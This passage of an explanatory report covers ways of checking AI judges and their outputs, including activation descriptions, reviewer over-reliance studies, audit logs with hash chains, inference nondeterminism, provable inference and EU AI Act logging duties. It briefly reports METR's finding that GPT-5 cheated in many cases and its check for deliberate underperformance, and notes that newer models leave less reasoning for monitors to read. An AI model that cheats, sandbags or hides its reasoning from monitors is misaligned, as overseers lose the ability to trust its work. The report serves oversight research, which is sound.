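3. Have a second, shortened copy rebuild the activation from the description alone.
4. Reward the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and train the second copy to rebuild it better.

The method measures success by the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture:

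1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

A value of 1 is a perfect copy, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction of an activation doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Anthropic explains that nobody can check the description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being accurate or even readable. To make them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies of the model on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. The descriptions kept the summaries' short paragraphs and headings, so their orderly appearance comes from this early training and isn't a sign that they are right.

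The descriptions have nevertheless led to findings the researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Before the model had written a word in the other language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

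The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. In one test, the model was about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it. So the description had partly captured something that affects the output.

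The descriptions also contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when details are wrong, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. For the claim about zelmorin's dose, a description that mentions a familiar dosing pattern would be a reason to rerun the judge with an altered leaflet, but it would not establish that the judge had ignored the leaflet. A single description that quotes a specific sentence would be especially weak evidence.

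Demand for such tools is growing because newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain a network completely and towards methods that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

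## Experiments with human reviewers

A score, a rationale or a warning is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI outputs and comparing the decisions of those who see the extra information with those of people who don't.

Researchers call accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. An aid that only makes people agree with the AI more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. An aid helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it affects their responses to the two differently, for example by making them reject more wrong outputs while accepting as many right ones as before.

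### Accuracy when most outputs are right

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about zelmorin and 90 of them are right. A reviewer who accepts every answer without reading it is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 errors.

Accuracy can even rise while error detection gets worse. Here is an invented case in which a reviewer judges the 100 answers first without reasons and then with them:

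| Answers | Judged correctly without reasons | Judged correctly with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers | 80 | 88 |
| 10 wrong answers | 6 | 4 |
| All 100 | 86 | 92 |

The reviewer's accuracy goes up by six points, but six wrong answers now reach patients instead of four.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that avoids this problem, which they call balanced verifiability. It sorts the answers into four groups according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without a justification. In each group, it takes the share that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The result is the plain average of the four shares:

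v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

For the same reviewer, the four groups could look like this:

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, accepted at first (FP) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answers, rejected at first (TN) | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Right answers, rejected at first (FN) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right answers, accepted at first (TP) | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

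The average is 2.55 / 4, or about 0.64, well below the 92% accuracy. A perfect rater scores 1. A rater who accepts everything gets shares of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and so scores 0.5. A rater who never changes a first verdict also scores 0.5.

A rater can score well on this measure while ignoring the justifications. If such a rater has the same 80% chance of judging any answer correctly each time they see it, they get about 0.8 in every group and score 0.8. The measure is therefore most informative when used to compare two kinds of justification for the same answers with the same raters.

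### Students with and without written solutions

Zhu and colleagues also ran a study with 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. The students judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw only the final result for eight answers and the model's full written solution for another eight, and nobody saw the same problem twice. They had up to four minutes per answer and could not use paper or a calculator.

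The reviewers were right 83.6% of the time without the solutions and 80.9% of the time with them. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the standard error of the difference is more than 4 points, so the 2.7-point drop could easily be due to chance. The result is fair evidence that the solutions don't help accuracy much, and very weak evidence that they hurt it.

These students could often solve the problem themselves, so a written solution added little. A patient who reads a claim about zelmorin and pregnancy usually can't work out whether it is true. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications help most when they contain something the rater would not otherwise know.

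### Justifications from stronger models

For larger tests, the researchers replaced the students with three small judge models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models' agreement with the students was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the results that follow describe model raters and only suggest how people would behave.

On the 40 problems, the model raters were 55% accurate when they had to judge an answer immediately, without the solution, and 85% accurate when they saw the solution. But the researchers had chosen half of the problems because an immediate verdict on them was wrong, so the first figure was bound to be low. The raters also reached 85% without the solution when they could reason briefly before judging.

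Zhu and colleagues then compared justifications written by seven models. The table shows results for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The middle columns give the share of wrong answers that raters caught when they could see the justification.

| Model that wrote the answer | Answers right | Caught, accepted at first | Caught, rejected at first | Balanced verifiability |
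|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The stronger models made far fewer mistakes, but the raters missed most of them. Stronger models may write more convincing justifications for wrong answers, or their remaining mistakes may be on the hardest questions, which a rater would get wrong however the solution was worded. The samples of wrong answers are also tiny. DeepSeek-V3 gave about eight wrong answers to 200 questions, and those were divided between two columns. On the harder MATH500 problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and still had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models, at 0.83. The results support the view that better models don't automatically write justifications that are easier to check, but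 they don't establish why.

The paper also describes verifiability as stagnant during training, but its tables only partly support this. For Tulu 3.1 8B on GSM8K, verifiability rose from 0.74 for the raw model to 0.85 after the first stage of further training, then fell to 0.84 in the finished model while accuracy kept rising. After the second stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, the raters caught 60% of the wrong answers they had accepted at first, down from 72%.

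The last experiments kept each answer fixed and rewrote its justification. Three rewrites changed only the style, by numbering the steps, making the language more formal or cutting repetition. On GSM8K, all three lowered balanced verifiability by 0.015 to 0.080 for all three models tested. On other datasets, their effects were small or inconsistent. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain usually gained less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well.

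Adding information helped more. In one method, a model compared the solution with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the measure by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics but did not help consistently on factual questions. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim in the justification and inserted a visible note next to any claim it judged false or could not verify. This raised the measure by 0.026 to 0.086.

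This is mildly encouraging, because a verification system supplies the same sort of outside information. But a rater who reads "this claim is incorrect" may simply follow the note. The note then helps only when the checker is right, and the rater is no better able to notice when it is wrong.

### Scores for an answer, a step or a word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied how displayed scores affect people who can also check the answers. The 192 participants lived in the United States, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a search panel before deciding.

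The researchers divided them into four groups of 48, which saw the same answers with different displays:

- **No score.**
- **One score per answer**, a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was.
- **One score per reasoning step**, in a diagram of the points for and against the main claim.
- **One score per word**, with darker red shading for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

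| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Per answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Per step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Per word | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

Word-level scores made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Agreement with right answers rose from 83% to 89%, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 52% to 57%. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, and accuracy stayed about the same.

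The same change in behaviour would look like a success in ordinary use, where most answers are right. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise from about 79% to 84%, even though they would accept more of the wrong answers. Someone who accepted every answer would be 90% accurate.

Step-level scores did not raise agreement, but people who saw them checked less outside the system. They may have treated the diagram as a check. Twelve people in this group explained afterwards why they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw one score per answer and four who saw scores per word. Some wrote that they trusted the AI or that it had summarised everything they needed. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives this group's overall link-opening rate as 32%, but also reports rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average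 to 32%.

Seeing scores also made people less confident in their own answers. On a five-point scale, confidence was 4.25 among people who saw no scores, 4.09 among those who saw a single score per answer, and 3.96 among those who saw step-level scores. This doubt would be useful if it led people to find errors, but none of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of how the researchers displayed and obtained each score. Only the step-level group saw a diagram of arguments, and the diagram might have discouraged checking even without numbers in it. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose not to correct the model's scores, which are often overconfident, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of well-calibrated scores. Developers have reason to measure link clicks and searches as well as accuracy,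 because a new display can reduce checking without visibly affecting agreement.

### Plain text and interactive layouts

Layout may affect people even when the content stays the same. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step text with three interactive formats. The first showed one step at a time, with matching colours for the same quantity. The second laid the solution out like lines of computer code, and the third drew it as a graph with arrows from each quantity to those calculated from it. All three kept the problem and a short summary of it on the screen.

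The researchers analysed results from 125 undergraduates. Each student used one format to review ten solutions to grade-school problems, deciding whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step had the mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced the displays from solutions with known errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
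|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on verdicts and on locating the mistake. The three did not differ significantly on verdicts, and no format was significantly faster than another.

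Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. A format that merely made students more suspicious would have raised the scores in the first column. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't find the wrong step through suspicion alone. There, students using the graph scored 19 points higher than those using plain text. The study can't measure false alarms well, because each student saw only one correct solution. The paper also prints the same overall test result for verdicts, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error.

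In Zhu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, numbering the steps made solutions to the same kind of problem slightly harder for model raters to judge. A good layout helps people keep their place in a long text and remember what each number stood for. A language model probably has less trouble doing either, so model raters may be poor substitutes for people when a developer is testing a layout.

Undergraduates also know grade-school arithmetic well enough to recognise a mistake once they look at the right step. A layout that shows which passage each step uses might help a reviewer of medical claims in the same way, but only if the reviewer knew enough to judge the step. The mistakes in this experiment were deliberately added to otherwise sound solutions. A model's own mistakes may fit better with the surrounding steps and be harder to spot.

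### Explanations that people can check

Research on older AI systems also produced mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with a recommendation from an AI. In one group of studies, explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI was much better at the task than the people were, and the two together never beat the AI alone. People may have become more accurate simply by following the AI's recommendations more often. In other studies, even poor explanations raised people's trust in the AI.

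"In Search of Verifiability", by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out. A person has to trust the AI or solve the maze, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching. Even an unreliable AI is useful when its answers are this easy to check. Suppose a person solves 80% of problems alone and an AI only 10%, but the person can always recognise a right answer from the AI. Together they solve 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

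Highlighting the words that influenced an AI usually doesn't let a reviewer check whether its answer is correct. When the AI calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the review does contain those words, but the rest of it may be scathing. A reviewer can, however, confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm.

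Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. By their account, the explanations in 24 did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together did not outperform whichever was better alone. In the other three they did, but showing only the recommendation and a confidence score also worked, so it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. In the remaining five, people could verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did so.

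A reviewer can verify the zelmorin dose from one sentence of the leaflet, but has to read the whole leaflet to verify that it mentions no restriction on food. A bad citation is also only weak evidence against a claim, because other text may support it.

On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation. A justification the model made up afterwards is good enough if the reviewer can use it to show that the answer is right. Faithful explanations are more useful for debugging a system or predicting where it will fail next.

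Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person is sensible to follow the AI, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. This is a fair point about a single decision, but a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes can't simply accept every output, however well that policy scores.

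A recent result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, is more favourable to written explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw an explanation by a language model got 72.5%. With explanations, people agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2%, up from 62.5%) and also answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5%, up from 27.5%), so the explanations did more than increase trust. These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people did better than the AI with the explanations and worse without them. Explanations by human experts helped less, and people who saw them got 55.5% right.

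Fok and Weld's theory is consistent with this result if a reader can check an LSAT argument against the text of the question. But they list written reasons for logical problems among the explanations that don't allow verification. The theory is hard to test because it is hard to decide in advance which explanations people can check. Even in the best condition, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

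### Evidence next to the explanation

If verification is what matters, people should benefit from having access to the source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, along with verdicts and certainty scores from a fact-checking system built on Qwen2.5 14B. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents each verdict was based on.

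Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less tended to use the documents. According to a summary of the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation.

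Easy access to the source documents probably matters a great deal. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the sources were ordinary web links, and participants opened at least one of them only 22% to 28% of the time. The finding that explanations did no harm may therefore depend on having the evidence one click away. But the new experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions, because every participant had them. The researchers also changed the task after a trial run in which people often read the documents and ignored the AI. They added a time limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

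### Physicians and research specialists

Professionals might behave differently from students and crowdworkers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools for judging AI output, tested members of the public. It suggests that professional data curators may be less inclined to accept a model's explanations. Two recent studies of specialists found large gains in accuracy but also some of the same weaknesses.

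Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then revise their own.

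The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the system. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They were no more accurate than the system alone. No physicians reconsidered their answers without the system, so part of the gain may come from reconsidering the question.

Following the system did the most harm when a physician had been right and the system was wrong. The table separates these cases by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported the system's answer.

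| Situation | No passage seemed to support the answer | A passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported the system's answer usually followed that answer, which helped them when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that such passages are more dangerous than no citation.

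The study can't establish that the passages caused the switch, because the researchers did not vary the citations. On a difficult question, a physician may be both less sure of the first answer and more inclined to see support in a passage. The 35% also comes from only 23 decisions. Still, the result is a strong reason for a reviewer to decide whether a passage proves the exact claim before asking whether the AI's answer sounds right.

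The other study, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), involved longer and harder work. PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on topics in which they had published. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers, 120 of which the researchers had altered to make them wrong. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the tests correctly, although they were confident in their verdicts. They then reviewed the verdicts of three AI agents in turn, each with a rationale based on documents the agent had found, and changed their own verdict when the agent had better evidence. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

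The paper breaks down how verdicts changed, and its figures match the round with the first and weakest agent. On 40 of the test claims, the specialists had been wrong and the agent right, and the specialists accepted the correction on 32. On another 23, the specialists had been right and the agent wrong, and the specialists kept their verdict on 19. Working alone, the agent was right on 73% of the claims and the specialists on 61%, while together they reached 80%. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this kind of result for rationales with evidence that a person can follow up.

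Some of the improvement may again come from rechecking the claims, since no group rechecked them without an agent. The specialists reconsidered a claim only when the agent disagreed with them, which left little chance of correcting a mistake they shared with it. In the first round, the specialists and the agent were both wrong on 16 of the 143 claims, and all 16 stayed wrong. Because most of the test claims were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, well above the specialists' first result.

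An operator could use hidden test claims in the same way to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors, since the right answers are already known. A quarter of the claims in Huang and colleagues' study were hidden tests. But invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, as with the citation thresholds that worked on unrelated passages and failed on relevant ones. Mistakes that the system made and someone later caught would be a better source of test claims. The operator should report separately the share of wrong claims that reviewers caught and the share of right claims that they accepted.

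## Audit logs and what they prove

Suppose a reviewer handles the claim that zelmorin is safe in pregnancy, which scored 0.35. Several months later a patient complains, and an auditor wants to know why the claim got that score. By then the operator may have replaced the judge model and the reviewer may have forgotten the case, so the audit log may be the only evidence left.

### What a log needs to hold

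An auditor who wants to reconstruct one score needs more than the claim and the number.

| Stored item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim as extracted and as sent to the judge | The system may have changed its meaning on the way |
| Every retrieved passage, with the version of the document | The judge may have had a passage that it did not cite, and the leaflet may have changed since |
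| The complete prompt | It may contain a misleading note, and small changes in wording can move a score |
| The model and its exact version | A vendor can update a model without changing its name |
| The sampling settings | They control how randomly the model picks its tokens |
| Tool calls and their results | The same search may return something else a month later |
| The raw scores, the stated reasons and the order in which they arose | A probability read after the reasons measures something different from one read before them |
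| The threshold | A score of 0.35 fails at a cut-off of 0.5 and passes at 0.3 |
| What the reviewer saw, opened and changed | The final decision may differ from the system's verdict |

Here are two invented log entries for the pregnancy claim, one for the score and one for the review:

```json
{
  "entry": 2,
  "time": "2026-11-18T09:14:07Z",
  "claim_extracted": "It is safe during pregnancy.",
  "claim_sent": "Zelmorin is safe during pregnancy.",
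  "source": {"file": "zelmorin-leaflet-v7.pdf", "hash": "5be2..."},
  "tool_calls": [{"search": "zelmorin pregnancy", "results": 1}],
  "passages": ["Few pregnant women have taken zelmorin."],
  "prompt": {"file": "support-check-12.txt", "hash": "c90d..."},
  "model": "example-judge-2026-10-02",
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0},
  "raw_scores": {"supported": 0.35, "refuted": 0.13, "not_enough_info": 0.52},
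  "score_read": "before rationale",
  "rationale": "Limited experience does not establish safety.",
  "threshold": 0.5,
  "verdict": "not supported",
  "previous_hash": "a41f..."
}
{
  "entry": 3,
  "time": "2026-11-18T09:31:40Z",
  "refers_to": 2,
  "reviewer": "R-08",
  "shown": ["claim", "passage", "rationale", "score"],
  "opened_leaflet": false,
  "action": "removed claim from answer",
  "previous_hash": "7c09..."
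}
```

The raw scores show, as the 0.35 alone does not, that the judge's highest score went to the option that the passage doesn't settle the matter, and only 0.13 went to the option that the passage refutes the claim. The second entry shows that the reviewer removed the claim without opening the leaflet. An auditor could not learn either fact from the table the reviewer saw.

If the operator trained its own scoring model, an auditor may also need to know how the operator produced it. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends a log of every use of the model, identifiers for each version of the training data, and a run number that lets someone reconstruct the whole process that produced the model.

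Storing the reasoning trace takes more space, but a right answer can come from an invalid trace, as in the manatee problem. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model calculates a patient's stroke risk score. One trace checks each rule against the patient's notes. The other makes four mistakes, including inferring high blood pressure from a kidney value when the notes state it outright. Both traces reach the correct score of 2, so an auditor could notice the difference only if the log includes the trace.

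### Chaining entries with hashes

An operator who controls a log can edit it, but hashes make later edits detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it:

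hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose claim scored 0.91 | none | a41f |
| 2 | Pregnancy claim scored 0.35 | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Reviewer removed the pregnancy claim | 7c09 | e2d6 |

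Suppose someone changes 0.35 to 0.85 in entry 2. The entry's hash changes to, say, 51b8, but entry 3 still stores the old hash, 7c09, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. A careful forger would therefore also update entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from e2d6 to something else. The chain is then consistent again, and the only remaining evidence of the edit is the old value e2d6, which helps only if someone outside the operator's control has a copy.

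A hospital that uses the checker could ask the operator for the latest hash every evening. The hospital could then detect any later change to the entries that hash covers. It could also detect deletions from the end of the log, which are otherwise hard to spot because the shorter chain is still valid. The operator could still rewrite anything added since the last evening. It could also keep two chains and show one to the hospital and the other to a regulator, so the people who hold hashes have to compare them from time to time.

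A hash chain protects entries only after they are added. If the operator runs the judge three times and logs only the run it likes best, the chain is still intact. If the system writes the wrong model name or time into an entry, the chain preserves the error. The chain also cannot show that a logged reason produced the score. Establishing that requires the experiments on reasoning traces described earlier.

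Operators can make discarded runs harder to hide by logging each request before they run it. A discarded run then leaves a numbered request without a result. But an operator could also leave the request out of the log, so an auditor still needs a count from someone other than the operator. For example, if the company behind the chatbot numbered the answers it sent for checking from 1 to 500 and the log has entries for only 493 of them, seven are missing.

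### Running a logged request again

An auditor who has the full input could try to reproduce the score. If the system picks tokens at random, the result may differ. Operators can turn this off by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time, but repeated runs often still produce different text.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds very many numbers, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one ranks first.

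In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. They asked Qwen3 235B to write about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

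They then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a test with the smaller Qwen3 8B, the repeatable version took about 60% longer than the ordinary one. An operator who controls the servers can use this method to remove one source of variation, but it doesn't help an auditor who sends requests to a vendor that uses ordinary software, or who no longer has access to the same version of the model.

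The effect of rounding on a score depends on how the system obtains the score. If it reads the probability of "supported" before the judge writes anything, rounding will usually change a score of 0.35 only slightly. If the judge writes a long trace first, one different token can lead to different reasons and a quite different score. An auditor should therefore repeat the request many times and look at the spread. If twenty reruns give scores between 0.30 and 0.40, the logged 0.35 is plausible. If all twenty give about 0.80, something in the record is probably wrong or missing. The auditor still needs a stored copy of the original output to establish what the system did that day, because reruns show only what it tends to do.

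### Proving which model ran

A log entry that names a model shows only which model the operator says it used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user can't currently check whether a response came from the model the developer claims. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit.

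The proposed remedy is a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a response. The provider first commits to the model, much as a hash commits an operator to a log, and then produces a proof for each response. These proofs are zkSNARKs, which are short and quick to check, and a client could verify them without learning the model's weights.

Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, has too much overhead for routine use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. An operator might therefore prove only a sample of its scores, which could be enough. If 5% of the scores came from a different model and an auditor demanded proofs for 100 scores chosen at random, the auditor would have an over 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. The auditor would have to choose the sample after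 the operator had committed to the responses, since otherwise the operator could run the right model just for those requests.

Such a proof confirms only one line of the log. The committed model may still have given a wrong score, and the operator may have sent it a misleading prompt.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Whether a verification system counts as high-risk depends on its use. A tool that scores the statements in job applications very likely does, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, but a tool that checks news articles for a newsroom probably doesn't.

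Under *Article 12* of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation in use. The Article does not list prompts, retrieved passages, model versions or thresholds, so a company could plausibly comply with a log that has too little detail to reconstruct even one score.

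The only detailed list in Article 12 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents nearly the same list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, but the text of the Article doesn't support that reading.

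Four other Articles matter to a reviewer:

- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output.
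- **Article 19** requires the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these Articles requires the reasons shown to a reviewer to accurately reflect how the model computed its output. A system could also give reviewers everything Article 14 requires without making them better at catching errors, as happened in several of the experiments with human reviewers.

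The six-month minimum is short for some harms. If a woman took zelmorin in early pregnancy because of a wrong answer, the damage might show only at birth, after the six months had ended. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a longer one may be compulsory for a medical tool. An operator would be unwise to assume that six months is enough.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them without changing the text of Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26. As National Law Review notes, the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit would otherwise have applied from August 2, 2026.

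| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit assessment (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

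Under the exemption for older systems, a checker that a private company launches in November 2027 may never have to meet these duties if its design stays much the same. Operators of such systems often replace their judge models, so regulators will have to decide whether a new judge is a significant change.

By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives protection equal to the AI Act's. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the logging requirement. The maker of a zelmorin checker that counts as a medical device may therefore have to look for its logging rules outside the AI Act.

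The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and retain any data needed to assess compliance. Companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI within very large platforms and search engines. A small company that builds a checker on someone else's model would normally answer to a national authority instead. An order to retain data can't recover a prompt the system never stored.

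### Summaries in place of raw traces

An operator can log only what it receives, and several large vendors don't provide their models' raw reasoning traces. OpenAI has shown summaries instead since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Anthropic returned the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models later that year. Google also began to show summaries of Gemini's reasoning in 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 gets the whole trace.

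Vendors have a commercial reason to show summaries instead of full traces, because a competitor can train its own model on the traces. For a reviewer, though, a summary is another step where information can be lost. If an expert's false remark influenced the judge and the summary doesn't mention it, the reviewer can't know whether the judge's trace omitted it or the summariser dropped it. In the planted-hint experiments, traces mentioned the hints much more often than final answers did, so a summary could easily lose those mentions.

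Outside evaluators sometimes see more evidence than the public does. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of the model cheating. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sato lists what METR redacted from its public report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and says that no redaction affected the conclusions.

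### Splitting a trace among auditors

In a 2025 version of their proposal, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, try to let outsiders check a trace without giving any of them the whole text:

1. The system divides the trace into small segments and records how they depend on one another.
2. It sends each segment to several auditors of a suitable type. A program checks arithmetic, a language model checks simpler reasoning, and people check the hardest parts.
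3. Each auditor first submits a hash of their vote and reveals the vote later, so nobody can copy the others.
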